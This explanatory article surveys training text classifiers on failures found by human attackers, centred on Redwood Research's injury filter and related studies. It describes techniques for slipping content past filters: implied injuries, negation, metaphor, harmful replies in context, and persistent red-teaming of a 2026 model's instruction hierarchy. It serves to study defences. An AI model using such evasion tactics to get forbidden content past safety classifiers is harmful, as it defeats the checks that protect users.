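# Training text classifiers on failures found by people: can it make them reliable when a single miss is costly?

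## What is the method, and what problem is it meant to solve?

A text classifier is a program that reads a piece of text and assigns it to a class. Mail providers use classifiers to filter out spam, forums use them to catch abusive comments, and companies that run language models use them to block some requests and answers. An occasional mistake in these jobs is usually tolerable. But when a single missed text could cause grave and irreversible harm, the developer needs to find the classifier's mistakes before that happens. One way to do this is adversarial training with human attackers. People write texts that the classifier gets wrong, the developer adds those texts to the training data with the correct labels and retrains the classifier, and the people then attack the new version.

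### Scores, thresholds and the two kinds of error

A modern text classifier is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training adjusts the parameters until the function's outputs match, as closely as possible, the labels that people have given to a large set of example texts. For a new text, the network computes a score between 0 and 1 that estimates how likely the text is to belong to the forbidden class, which is whatever the developer wants to keep out, such as threats or descriptions of injuries. The system rejects every text that scores above a threshold chosen by the developer and accepts the rest.

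A false negative is a forbidden text that the classifier accepts. A false positive is a harmless text that it rejects. Take ten texts, four of them forbidden, with scores of 0.95, 0.80, 0.30 and 0.04, and six of them harmless, with scores of 0.40, 0.15, 0.10, 0.02, 0.01 and 0.01. The choice of threshold then has these effects:

| Threshold | False negatives | False positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 of 4 forbidden texts | 0 of 6 harmless texts |
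| 0.2 | 1 of 4 | 1 of 6 |
| 0.03 | 0 of 4 | 3 of 6 |

A stricter threshold catches more forbidden texts but also rejects more harmless ones, because it doesn't improve the classifier's ability to tell them apart. At a threshold of zero, the system misses nothing but is useless because it rejects every text. How strict a developer can make the threshold depends on the job. A filter on a program that writes stories can be very strict, because the program can write another sentence when the filter rejects one. But no usable threshold catches a forbidden text that scores as low as the blandest harmless one, and attackers look for such texts.

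### High-stakes reliability

The term "high-stakes reliability" comes from *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022), which reports an experiment at the research organisation Redwood Research with a filter meant to keep physical injuries out of machine-written stories. The paper defines the term using a measure of average-case performance, which is how well the system does its ordinary work, and a notion of catastrophic failure, which must not happen even once in real use. In the experiment, human judgements of the stories' quality supplied the average-case measure, and any injury the filter let through counted as a catastrophe. Both parts are necessary, because a filter that rejected everything would avoid catastrophic failures but do its ordinary work badly.

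The definition also assumes that during training the developer has a process, such as careful reading by several people, that reliably recognises a catastrophic failure in any example. In deployment that process is too expensive to run on everything, so the classifier has to do the checking instead. Ziegler and colleagues give the example of a few tens of thousands of outputs that people could examine during training, compared with hundreds of millions in deployment. The Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* starts from much the same premise, with a catastrophe detector that is affordable in training but too expensive to run on every later output.

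Adversarial training assumes that people can tell good actions from bad ones, which sets aside a difficulty that may be just as large. Daniel Ziegler, who led the experiment, told Filan in *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler* that he divides the problem of making advanced AI safe into two parts, a division he credits to the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. The first is that sometimes nobody can tell a good action from a bad one, so the training signal is poor. The second is that sometimes people can tell but cannot check every action, and one bad action is enough for disaster. Adversarial training addresses the second problem.

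Ordinary standards of accuracy are far too low when the stakes are high. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of texts makes 100,000 errors if a deployed system sends it a hundred million texts. Many of these errors may be false positives, but you can't tell how many from the accuracy figure. If one text in a thousand is forbidden, a program that accepts everything is also 99.9% accurate, and it misses all 100,000 forbidden texts.

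The relevant measure is the rate of false negatives per output. At a rate of one in a hundred million, a developer should expect one miss per hundred million outputs, and if misses are independent, the chance of at least one is about 63%. Reducing that chance to 1% requires a rate of roughly one in ten billion. Engineers express such reliability in "nines", with 99.9% being three nines. Ziegler told Filan that his team wanted as many nines as it could get, whereas academic work on attacks against image classifiers might report success on about half of the cases.

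Random checks cannot establish rates like these. If raters examine 30,000 randomly drawn outputs and find no miss, the true miss rate could still be one in 10,000, because a classifier with that rate would pass this check about 5% of the time. A miss rate of one in 10,000 means 10,000 misses in a hundred million outputs. The random sample also comes from ordinary use (in-distribution data), so it contains few or no examples of what the classifier would meet if circumstances changed or somebody tried to fool it.

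### The loop

In adversarial training, the developer uses the same human labour to search for failures instead of waiting for them to turn up in a random sample.

1. Attackers get access to the current classifier, typically through a web page that returns a score for whatever they type. They write and rewrite until a text that they consider forbidden scores low enough for the classifier to accept it.
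2. Raters decide whether the text really belongs to the forbidden class. If it does, it is an adversarial example: the classifier gets it wrong and people get it right. If the raters find it harmless, the classifier had it right and the attacker has found nothing.
3. The developer adds the confirmed examples, with their correct labels, to the earlier training data and trains a new model on the whole.
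4. The attackers turn to the new model, and the cycle begins again. One pass through it is a round.

Someone attacking an injury filter might start with "He broke his arm" and get a score of 0.99. "His arm bent in a place where arms do not bend" might lower the score to 0.3, and "From that day he had to learn to write with his left hand" might lower it to 0.001. A human reader can tell that something happened to his right hand. If the classifier misses the injury, the sentence goes into the training data labeled as an injury, and the attacker has to think of something else in the next round.

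This is a form of adversarial training, which NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines as repeatedly generating adversarial examples and inserting them, correctly labelled, during training. NIST counts it among the most promising defences, but notes that it can reduce accuracy on ordinary inputs. The definition doesn't require a person to generate the examples, and in research on images, software nearly always does.

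### Where the idea came from

The version of the method that uses people draws heavily on contests in software security. In *Build It, Break It, Fix It*, Ruef, Hicks and colleagues (2016) described a contest in which teams wrote a program to a given specification, searched each other's programs for defects, then repaired their own. They held three such contests in 2015, with 116 teams. Teams had to prove each defect with a test case that succeeded on a reference program and failed on the program under attack, and the organisers' software checked this automatically.

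*Towards Linguistically Generalizable NLP Systems* (Ettinger, Rao and colleagues, 2017) brought the contest to language processing. It did so because developers usually train and test a system on texts from one source and count every error alike. A phenomenon that is rare in those texts therefore hardly affects the result, and training does little to make the system handle it. The paper's example is negation, since a system that ignores the word "not" loses little accuracy on average but is badly wrong whenever the word matters. The breakers worked with minimal pairs, two sentences that differ in one deliberate change. A breaker could change "I love this movie!" to "I'm mad for this movie!", which is still praise but contains a word that a crude system might take for a complaint.

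The language contest ended with the scoring and had no repair step. In *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019) restored that step. Paid crowdworkers tried to fool a classifier that detects offensive messages, and the researchers then retrained it, repeating the whole sequence over several rounds.

Christiano (2016) arrived at the same loop from theory in a short essay, *Learning with Catastrophes*. He defined a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. He imagined an oracle, such as a human quality analyst, that can recognise catastrophes during training but is not available once the system acts in the world. He judged a learning method by the probability of a catastrophe and by its performance as long as none occurs. With unlimited calls to the oracle, the problem is easy. Run the system in every possible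 environment, add each catastrophe to its training data as an example of what to avoid, and repeat until none is left. For a competent learner, this process provably ends, but it is infeasible in practice because the number of possible environments grows exponentially. Christiano therefore proposed replacing the exhaustive search with an adversary that tries to provoke a catastrophe. The hope is that if a good adversary cannot provoke one, none will occur in the world. He wrote that the approach had "serious problems" and that he did not think it could work on its own. He later proposed the injury experiment to Redwood Research.

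### Any text at all

Most machine learning researchers associate the phrase "adversarial example" with something narrower, namely an image that an attacker has altered too slightly for a person to notice, but that a network misclassifies. A common rule limits the change in each pixel to 8/255 of the brightness range. The rule is convenient because it gives the attacker a bounded space that software can search efficiently. It also means nobody has to check the correct label, because a picture of a cat with imperceptible changes is still a picture of a cat.

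Words cannot be changed in small steps the way a pixel's brightness can, and as Dinan and colleagues point out, a small change to a sentence can change its meaning completely. For example, "nobody was hurt" and "somebody was hurt" differ by only a few letters. More importantly, looking only at small changes to existing text leaves out most of what a developer has to fear, because a person who wants to get a forbidden text past a filter has no reason to stay close to one that already exists.

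*Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018), which Christiano co-wrote, dropped the restriction for images. It proposed a contest in which attackers could submit any picture that was unmistakably a bird or a bicycle, not just a slightly altered version of an existing picture. A defending program could abstain when unsure, but one confident mistake was enough to break it, and it had to survive 90 days of attack to win the main prize. Human judges had to label the pictures because there was no original to take the label from, and an attack counted only if they were unanimous. Brown and colleagues also argued that defences against restricted attacks do not add up to a general defence, because a network that withstands small changes to every pixel can still fail when the image is slightly rotated.

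Adversarial examples in the injury experiment, and in the rest of this subject, are unrestricted in the same sense, which makes the problem more realistic and much harder. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that researchers have not solved even the bounded image problem after a decade of work. They also argue that researchers can't use most of the tools behind their limited progress on images to defend language models, because there is no meaningful bound on the attacker.

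### The formula behind the loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, gave adversarial training its standard mathematical form:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\left[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $x$ for an input from the ordinary data $D$, and $y$ for its correct label. The loss $L$ measures how wrong the classifier is. With the usual choice of loss, a forbidden text that scores 0.9 has a loss of about 0.1, and one that scores 0.01 has a loss of about 4.6. The attacker may make any change $\delta$ in the set $S$. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the allowed change that makes the classifier most wrong. The outer minimum is the training, which chooses parameters that keep the loss from these worst changes low on average over the data.

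When any text is allowed there is no starting input to change. For the false negatives the formula then becomes

$$\min_{\theta}\; \max_{x\in F} L(\theta,\, x,\, \text{forbidden})$$

where $F$ is the set of all texts that careful raters would judge forbidden. (A classifier that rejects everything solves this perfectly, which is why the definition of high-stakes reliability needs its average-case half.) Nobody can write down $F$, and no program can search it from end to end. The human attackers stand in for the inner maximum.

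The value of the result depends on how good a substitute they are. If the true maximum is low, no allowed attack succeeds, and Mądry and colleagues rightly call this a guarantee. They also had evidence that their search came near the maximum for their image networks. When they started it from 100,000 random points around the same image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. Even so, their best network for CIFAR10, a standard collection of small photographs, classified only 46% of images correctly under the strongest attack. There is no comparable check for human attackers. The worst text they find gives only a lower bound on how bad the worst possible text is, and the gap between the two is unknown. People are still used because, according to Rando and colleagues, their attacks still outperform automatic ones on language models.

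### Three conditions for success

The loop replaces each unmanageable element of the formula with something that people can do, and each replacement brings a condition with it.

The method replaces the maximum over all forbidden texts with a search by a limited number of people in limited time, who have to find the kinds of failure that matter. Ziegler and colleagues themselves say that training pushes the model away from catastrophic failures if the attacks cover the space of catastrophic inputs well enough. Ruef and colleagues warned that even their software contest could not promise to find every defect, because breakers may lack time or skill, or may prefer the easy bugs. A fall in successful attacks may therefore mean that the classifier has improved or that the attackers have run out of ideas.

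The formula also assumes that the set of forbidden texts is known. In practice, raters decide which texts are forbidden, and they have to label them correctly. In the software contest, a reference program could do this. No such program exists for injuries in fiction, and if raters label a veiled injury as harmless, retraining teaches the classifier to accept that sort of text. Correct labeling gets even harder with more capable systems. Christiano expected that a powerful system might take catastrophic actions that look harmless to a human judge, and thought that the judge would then have to be a team of people and AI systems.

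Finally, the outer minimum ranges in principle over every forbidden text, but the developer can train only on the few thousand that somebody has written down. The model therefore has to learn the kind of failure as well as the instance. In one of the 2015 software contests, builders answered 2,252 test cases with 375 repairs, about six per repair. Ruef and colleagues called test cases fixed by the same repair "morally the same", and human judges could read the changed code to confirm that it corrected one defect. Retraining produces no change that judges could inspect in this way. It shifts a great many parameters slightly until the score of the offending sentence rises. The score may rise because the network now recognises injuries that a text only implies, or because it now associates left hands and handwriting with the forbidden class. The developer can tell which only by testing the model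 on new texts, including some that imply other injuries without mentioning hands and harmless ones about people who write with their left hand.

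## Do repeated rounds of human attack make a classifier better?

From 2019 onwards, several groups ran repeated rounds of human attack and retraining on language tasks, and tested the retrained models on texts outside the training data. Later models were harder for people to fool and better at handling the kinds of attack they had trained on. On texts from other sources, they usually did no better than models trained on ordinary examples, and sometimes did worse. Attackers could always find more failures. In the longest experiment, the best model still got about one in six test items wrong after twenty rounds.

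### Three rounds against an offensive-language filter

Dinan and colleagues built their first filter on BERT, a general-purpose language model from Google. They trained it on about 115,000 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, a tenth of them offensive. Crowdworkers then tried to write messages that would get past the filter but that they considered unacceptable in a friendly chat with someone they had just met online. They could earn five points, with two tries for each point. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the newest one. The researchers collected 1,000 successful attacks per round.

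The workers' mean score fell from 4.56 out of 5 in the first round to 2.56 in the second and 1.6 in the third. The workers probably hadn't run out of ideas, because the original filter accepted about 83% of the messages they wrote in the third round, up from 74% in the first. The newest filter accepted about 19% of the same messages, so the retraining must account for most of the drop in scores.

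To check whether any 3,000 extra offensive messages would have helped as much as the attacks, the researchers collected 3,000 from other workers who had no filter to beat, and trained a separate series of models on those. They then tested both series on 100 third-round attacks that they had kept out of the training data. The model trained on all three rounds of attacks caught 50 of them, and the model trained on the non-adversarial messages caught 8. Training on attacks therefore helped far more against new attacks, but the model still missed half of them despite having trained on 800 others from the same round.

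The retrained filter also rejected more harmless comments. On the original Wikipedia test set, the share of offensive comments it caught rose from 81.5% to 86.1%, but its precision, the share of rejected comments that really were offensive, fell from 85.3% to 71.4%. Its F1, a score that combines these two measures, fell from 83.4 to 78.0. A stricter threshold would have produced the same pattern, and the researchers did readjust the threshold after each training run to suit the new data. Nothing suggests, therefore, that the filter had become better at telling offensive comments from harmless ones in ordinary text. A stricter threshold is a much weaker explanation for the result on third-round attacks, because there the adversarially trained model also had higher precision (75% against 47%).

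The attacks changed over the rounds. Profanity appeared in 18% of the messages that workers wrote when they had no filter to beat, but in about 1% of third-round attacks. The word "not" became more than three times as common, and workers turned to figures of speech such as "snakes hiding in the grass", in which no single word is offensive.

After the third round, the researchers let the attackers reply to a conversation instead of writing a standalone message. The mean score rose to 2.89, even though the attackers now faced the best filter so far. The new format let them suggest something offensive without saying it. For example, "Yes, you should definitely do it!" is harmless alone but cruel as an answer to "Should I hurt myself?" The filter had been trained to judge single messages, so more examples of single messages could not have prepared it for this. A retrained model that also read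 the conversation reached an F1 of 66.4 on such replies, compared with 59.0 for one that read only the reply. A much simpler classifier, which averages the meanings of individual words, did worse with the conversation than without it. To fix this weakness, the researchers had to collect new examples, give the model the conversation as well as the reply, and choose a network that could use both.

### Longer loops on inference and hate speech

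In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) ran three rounds of human attack on natural language inference, a task in which a model reads a passage and a statement and decides whether the statement is definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither. Crowdworkers received a passage and a target answer, and had to write a statement for which that answer was right but the model gave a different one. An example counted as a confirmed error if two other workers agreed with the writer, with a third to break ties. Mean working time per confirmed error rose from 199 seconds in the first round to 355 in the second, then fell to 284 in the third.

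In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) ran four rounds of human attack on a hate-speech classifier. The classifier was RoBERTa, a stronger successor to BERT, first trained on about 469,000 entries from eleven public datasets. Twenty trained annotators then wrote about 10,000 new entries per round. From the second round on, half of these were perturbations, small edits that turn a hateful text into a harmless one or the reverse. For example, an annotator could keep an insult but change its target from an ethnic group to the local council. Annotators made these edits without seeing the classifier's prediction, so only the other half were attacks in the strict sense.

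The table gives the error rates of the model under attack in each of the three studies, with the errors on hate speech split by type.

| Share of attackers' texts | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensive messages that got past the filters | 74.3% | 31.1% | 18.3% | – |
| Inference examples with a confirmed error | 18.3% | 8.1% | 8.6% | – |
| Hate-speech task, all errors | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
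| Hateful texts accepted (false negatives) | 49.2% | 29.7% | 35.1% | 31.7% |
| Harmless texts rejected (false positives) | 64.6% | 38.9% | 20.5% | 23.7% |

The overall error rate on hate speech halved, but the classifier missed a slightly larger share of hateful texts in the fourth round than in the second. All of its overall improvement after the second round came from rejecting fewer harmless texts. If a single missed text matters, a falling overall error rate is therefore not enough to show that the classifier has become more reliable.

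This is partly because the attacks got harder. From the third round on, annotators drew on real hateful websites. Covert hostility, which the classifier misses more often, rose from 15% of hateful entries in the second round to 29% in the fourth. But the classifier also showed no sign of improving on explicit threats, which are the most egregious entries to miss. It missed 18.4% of them in the second round, 17.7% in the third and 18.3% in the fourth, though the last figure is rough because it rests on only 82 threats.

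Vidgen and colleagues also tested every version of the classifier on the same fourth-round texts, which is a fairer comparison. The original model scored 60.9 out of 100 (F1 averaged over the two classes). Adding the first round of data did not change the score, adding the second raised it to 74.8, and adding the third raised it to 76.0. Nearly all of the gain came with the second round, when the annotators worked from a list of known weaknesses and wrote the first perturbations.

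The most impressive result comes from HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test cases that probe 29 abilities, such as recognising a negated insult. Accuracy on it rose from 60% for the first model to 95% for the fourth. The researchers warned that the test was not fully independent, because the list of weaknesses they had given the annotators included much of what HateCheck tests. A good score on HateCheck also shows only that a model lacks particular weaknesses. *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators* (2024), a German project with four rounds and 10,996 examples, found gains of 18 to 20 percentage points on its own test set and on HateCheck. Its annotators received candidate texts to check or to draw ideas from, which made them faster and their examples more effective.

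### What else changes between rounds

Attackers' success rates are hard to compare across rounds because so much else changes. Nie and colleagues switched from BERT to RoBERTa after the first round and added another dataset to the training mix. The drop in the success rate from 18.3% to 8.1% therefore reflects a stronger network and more ordinary data as well as the adversarial examples. In the third round, they added passages from news, fiction, court transcripts and how-to guides to the Wikipedia passages used earlier. The success rate on Wikipedia passages alone kept falling, to 6.9%, but the rate across all sources rose to 8.6%. Attackers also regained some success in the offensive-language study when it introduced conversations.

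Attackers also learn. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, described their own attempts to fool a question-answering model that did not change. When they worked alone, none of their attacks succeeded in the first session, but 44%, 50% and 61% succeeded in the next three. Each success took about 26 minutes. These figures come from only 43 attempts by specialists in linguistics and language processing, so they may not hold for crowdworkers. But if attackers improve with practice, the classifier can be getting better even when their success rate stays flat.

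Retraining can also fix failures by chance. In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) asked crowdworkers to write questions about a passage that a model answered incorrectly. They then retrained the model on its original data, without the new questions, changing only the random starting point and the order of the examples. The original BERT model had answered none of the collected questions correctly, but the retrained versions answered about 19% correctly. For RoBERTa, the figure was 16%. A classifier that catches a fifth of its old failures after retraining may therefore have learned nothing from them. After training on 10,000 adversarial questions, BERT correctly answered 37% of questions it had not trained on, about twice what chance would explain.

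### One round, with workers assigned at random

None of these studies shows what would have happened if the same workers had spent the same effort writing ordinary examples. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) tested this in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning crowdworkers to three groups. Two groups earned a 15-cent bonus for each question that fooled a model, which was BERT for one group and ELECTRA, a similar network, for the other. The third group wrote questions with no model present. All three worked from the same passages and received the same base pay. The researchers then trained models on equal numbers of adversarial and ordinary questions, with at most five per passage.

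Training on adversarial questions usually helped models answer the adversarial questions that Bartolo and colleagues had collected. A RoBERTa model trained on questions that had fooled BERT scored about 6 to 10 percentage points higher than one trained on ordinary questions, depending on the test set. Ordinary training usually worked better on twelve question-answering datasets from other sources. BERT did significantly better with it on nine of the twelve, and by more than 10 points on six of those nine. On biomedical questions, BERT gave exactly the right answer 35.1% of the time after ordinary training and 23.5% after adversarial training. The adversarially trained models often did better on the DROP dataset, but its makers had also collected it by trying to fool a model.

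This may be because workers who earn a bonus for fooling the model have a reason to avoid whatever it does well. Both models seem to have been good at finding dates and names. In comparable samples, 148 of the ordinary questions began with "when", compared with 50 of those that had fooled BERT. A model trained only on successful attacks therefore gets few easy examples, which it also needs.

Kaushik and colleagues tested this by replacing the successful attacks with a random selection of everything the attackers had written, whether or not it had fooled the model. Models trained on the random selection usually did better, both on the outside datasets and on the adversarial questions from the earlier study. This seems to conflict with Nie and colleagues' finding that training on confirmed errors helped much more than training on the same number of unverified examples, which included statements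 the model had got right. But Nie and colleagues tested their models on attacks from their own rounds. When Kaushik and colleagues similarly tested RoBERTa on new questions from the same collection, all of which had fooled BERT, training on the successful attacks was slightly better. Training on successful attacks probably helps a model most against similar attacks, while including failed attempts helps keep it competent at everything else.

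Developers can also mix adversarial examples with ordinary data. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform for collecting such examples, recommends this. In experiments by Bartolo and colleagues, RoBERTa's F1 on ordinary questions was 82.8 after training on 10,000 ordinary questions but 72.1 after training on 10,000 that had fooled RoBERTa itself. Adding the adversarial questions to a full set of about 88,000 ordinary ones did not lower F1 on ordinary questions. Nie and colleagues also kept ordinary data in the mix and saw no decline on the standard inference tests. However, the filter built by Dinan and colleagues lost precision on Wikipedia comments even though they kept training it on such comments.

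### Twenty rounds on ten passages

Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, tested what happens when the loop runs for much longer. To make this practical, they used only ten paragraphs from old books, on subjects such as yellow fever and the life of Michael Faraday. Crowdworkers wrote statements that either followed from a paragraph or did not. With so few passages, 550 statements per round were enough for the model to improve quickly, and each round took about a day.

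The researchers ran three versions of the experiment side by side for twenty rounds, with different workers in each. In the first, workers wrote statements with no model present. In the second, they tried to fool a fixed model. In the third, they tried to fool an updated model, retrained after every round on everything collected so far. At least three other workers checked the label of every statement, and the researchers discarded statements on which the checkers disagreed. Each version ended with about 7,000 usable examples.

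For the test, eight researchers wrote 1,000 new statements about the same ten paragraphs without trying to fool a model, then dropped 21 whose labels were unclear. Nobody selected the statements for being hard for any particular model, so the test measures how well a model understands the paragraphs.

For the first four rounds, the model trained on ordinary data was the most accurate. Its accuracy then levelled off, while the models trained on adversarial data continued to improve. After twenty rounds, the model trained on attacks against the updated model was right 84.4% of the time and made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary data. The model trained on attacks against the fixed model scored between the two, and all the differences were statistically significant. Human accuracy on the same test was 93.2%, so the best model made more than twice as many errors as people, despite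 having about 700 training examples for each paragraph. The researchers stopped at twenty rounds because performance on their validation data was levelling off.

The fixed model also provides a control that the earlier studies lacked. Workers fooled it at a roughly constant rate over the twenty rounds, while their success rate against the updated model fell. The workers had not become worse at attacking, so the fall reflects an improvement in the updated model.

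Wallace and colleagues attributed their result to the diversity of the data and to its artefacts, which are accidental patterns that let a model guess the label without doing the task. To measure one kind of artefact, they trained a model to predict the labels from the statements without the paragraphs. Such a model should do little better than always guessing the more common label. It was right 75.4% of the time on the ordinary data, so the wording of the statements often revealed the label, and about 69% or 70% of the time on the two adversarial datasets. These patterns are less useful to people writing against a model, because a statement whose label the model can guess from its wording will not fool it.

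Both adversarial datasets were about equally low in this artefact, so it can't explain why the updated model produced better data than the fixed one. The difference may come from diversity. Workers who attack a fixed model can use the same trick for twenty rounds, and by one measure their statements resembled each other slightly more than ordinary ones did. Once an updated model has learned a trick, workers have to find another. Their statements were the least alike of the three sets and had the greatest variety of word pairs, and their syntax grew more complex over the rounds. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers measured these properties afterwards and did not vary them, so the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed.

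### Why one round and twenty rounds give different answers

Kaushik and colleagues ran one round of attack and found that adversarial data was often worse than ordinary data for training, while Wallace and colleagues ran twenty rounds and found that it was better. The amount of data does not explain the difference, because the single round produced training sets of 11,000 to 15,000 questions and each version of the twenty-round experiment produced only about 7,000 examples in total.

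However, those questions were spread over thousands of passages, with about three or four per passage, while the twenty-round experiment had about 700 examples for each of its ten passages. A few hard examples on a subject leave most of it uncovered, and they are difficult to learn from without easier ones. With hundreds of examples, the hard cases begin to cover the subject, while more ordinary examples mostly repeat what the model already knows. This fits the results of the twenty-round experiment, where ordinary data worked better at first but worse later. Updating the model helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because even the attacks on the fixed model eventually produced a better classifier than ordinary data did.

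The two studies also used different tests, which explains some of their disagreement. The gains over twenty rounds appeared on new statements about the same ten paragraphs. When Wallace and colleagues tested their three final models on two outside inference datasets, all three did about equally well, and no better than the model they had started from. Neither study found a general advantage on unfamiliar material. The twenty-round experiment showed that repeated attacks can improve a classifier within a narrow area that the attackers have covered densely. That result is the more relevant one for a developer who wants to keep one kind of content out of one kind of text, provided that the area is narrow. The set of all texts that describe an injury, for instance, is much larger than the set of reasonable statements about ten paragraphs.

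Adversarial examples cost about twice as much as ordinary ones because workers took longer to write and check them. Wallace and colleagues still judged a few adversarial examples to be better value than many ordinary ones. *Dynabench* warns that the cost is likely to rise with each round, since attackers need more attempts to fool a better model.

### Do the examples help other models?

Developers often replace their models, but failures found by attacking an old model can be nearly as useful for training its replacement as failures found by attacking the replacement itself. Bartolo and colleagues collected three sets of 10,000 training questions, one against each of three models of increasing strength, BiDAF (an older type of network), BERT and RoBERTa. They tested RoBERTa on the hardest questions, the ones that had fooled RoBERTa itself. Its F1 was 22.1 after training on ordinary questions,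 39.9 after training on questions that had fooled the much weaker BiDAF, and 41.0 after training on questions that had fooled RoBERTa.

The twenty-round data also improved ALBERT, a different network that no worker had attacked. When Wallace and colleagues trained ALBERT on it, accuracy rose from 69.1% to 83.1% with the ordinary data, 84.6% with the attacks on the fixed model and 85.8% with the attacks on the updated one. The ranking matched RoBERTa's, but the advantage of adversarial over ordinary data was only about half as large, so some of what the attackers had found was probably specific to the model they attacked.

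Some models could not learn from the attacks. After training on 10,000 questions of the kind that had fooled it, BiDAF did no better on such questions and lost more than 30 points of F1 on ordinary ones. Other weaknesses seem to be shared by a family of models. In *Adversarial NLI*, RoBERTa scored 44.4% on the third-round test after training on all three rounds. XLNet, which the workers had never attacked, scored 48.3% after training on the same data. Nie and colleagues concluded that the workers had found examples that RoBERTa struggles with in general, and that more examples alone would not fix this.

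### How far could more rounds go?

*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) analysed the loop mathematically under generous assumptions. It assumes that a perfect classifier exists, though training may not find it, and that training always produces a classifier with an error rate of at most ε on the mixture of texts it is given. It also assumes that in every round the attackers return a representative sample of all the current classifier's errors. The next training mixture combines the original texts with the failures from all the rounds so far.

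Suppose ε is 1%. The original classifier is wrong on at most 1% of texts, and those failures make up half of the next training mixture. The next classifier may be wrong on 1% of that mixture. In the worst case, all of its errors fall on the earlier failures, and it is wrong on 2% of them. Both classifiers are therefore wrong on at most 2% of 1% of texts, or 0.02%. If the developer trains a third classifier in the same way and takes a majority vote of the three, the vote is wrong only where at least two of them are, which by the same arithmetic is no more than about 0.1% of texts. In general, three rounds reduce the error from ε to a small multiple of ε².

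Further rounds come with no such guarantee. Shirali and colleagues proved that, for any number of rounds, there are cases in which the error of the vote stays at or above ε²/8. As failures accumulate, each earlier batch makes up a smaller share of the mixture, so a classifier can get that batch wrong again and still keep its total error below ε. With ε at 1%, the floor is one error in 80,000 texts. This is a worst case, and the proof does not show that a real classifier must get stuck there. But in simulations with photographs and with inference examples, the error also levelled off above zero, even though the researchers had kept only examples that a single classifier could get entirely right.

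Wallace and colleagues saw steady gains over many more than three rounds, which is consistent with the theory. The theory assumes that each round reveals the full range of a classifier's failures, but workers in a real round find only a few hundred, so twenty real rounds may amount to less than one theoretical round. The developer can bring the error down to the order of ε³ by running the three-round procedure three times and combining the results by vote, but this makes the process much more complicated.

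Unreliable labels make the problem worse. If raters label some kinds of text more or less at random, no classifier can get those texts right, and attackers return them as failures in round after round. When such texts are more common than ε, they eventually take up a large share of the training mixture, and the classifier gets worse at everything else. The hate-speech study gives some reason to worry about this, because agreement between its annotators fell from 0.82 in the second round to 0.55 in the third and 0.52 in the fourth, as the texts became subtler. On this scale, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce.

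### Persistent attackers against a 2026 model

People can still fool the language models of 2026, which are far stronger than BERT or RoBERTa, though less often after the models are trained against attacks. *IH-Challenge* (2026) presents a dataset for training models to respect an instruction hierarchy, in which some instructions, such as those from the company that runs a service, take precedence over others, such as those from its users. The researchers hired 127 remote workers to attack OpenAI's GPT-5-Mini before and after this kind of training, and let them refine each attack as often as they liked. Unlike the earlier studies, this one tested a single course of training rather than repeated rounds.

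The workers succeeded on 36.2% of tasks against the original model and 11.7% against the trained one, although they made more attempts per task against the trained model (52 on average, up from 33). When the trained model also checked its own outputs for violations, their success rate per task fell to 7.1%. Only 0.4% of individual attempts against the trained model succeeded, but the rate per task was much higher because the workers kept trying.

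## How was the injury classifier built and attacked?

In the studies so far, a model could get one text in six wrong and count as a success. Redwood Research wanted a story-writing system that would never describe a new injury, however the story began. Surge AI, a data-labelling company that supplied many of the attackers, put the target at 99.999% reliability. Ziegler and colleagues built the system from two language models, one that writes sentences and a filter that rejects those describing a new injury, and had people attack the filter. The finished filter was reliable on ordinary stories, but attackers could still get injuries past it.

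### The task

The system receives a prompt of three sentences of fan fiction, which is amateur writing about characters from existing books, films and games. It has to write a fourth sentence, called the completion, that continues the story without introducing an injury. The prompt and completion together are called a snippet. The prompt may already contain injuries. For example, if a knight is bleeding in the prompt, the completion may continue the story but may not give him a second wound.

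Raters judged each completion by its most natural reading. A completion counted as injurious if it introduced a new injury to a living person or animal, or revealed that an injury in the prompt was worse than the prompt suggested. Illness and death counted as injuries. The harm had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut and had to have begun by the end of the completion, so a bomb that would go off in 20 seconds did not count.

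This definition is hard to apply to fan fiction. The raters' instructions ran to eight pages, according to *Can This AI Save Teenage Spy Alex Rider From A Terrible Fate?*, an Astral Codex Ten blog essay about the project. Injuries to vampires, elves, werewolves and dragons counted, but injuries to skeletons, zombies and AIs did not.

The choice of injuries was arbitrary. Ziegler and colleagues wanted a task simple enough that they could push reliability to a level machine learning research rarely studies. People without special training also had to be able to recognise a failure, and small models had to perform acceptably. But they did not make the task simple enough for a program to check. Ziegler told Filan that real tasks involve fuzzy human judgements, and that researchers with an automatic checker would be tempted to use it far more often than they could ever consult people.

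### The writer and the filter

The sentences came from GPT-Neo, a freely available language model with 2.7 billion parameters, which the researchers trained further on stories from fanfiction.net. They used only a small part of their archive of about 300 gigabytes and took the files in alphabetical order, so the generator learned mostly from stories about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. By the time they considered correcting this mistake, they had already collected a lot of data with the generator, and they decided to keep it. Ziegler thought that the tests on ordinary stories might cover too narrow a range of injuries as a result, and that a weaker generator might have made it easier for the filtered system to match its quality. The prompts were more varied because the researchers drew them from the whole archive.

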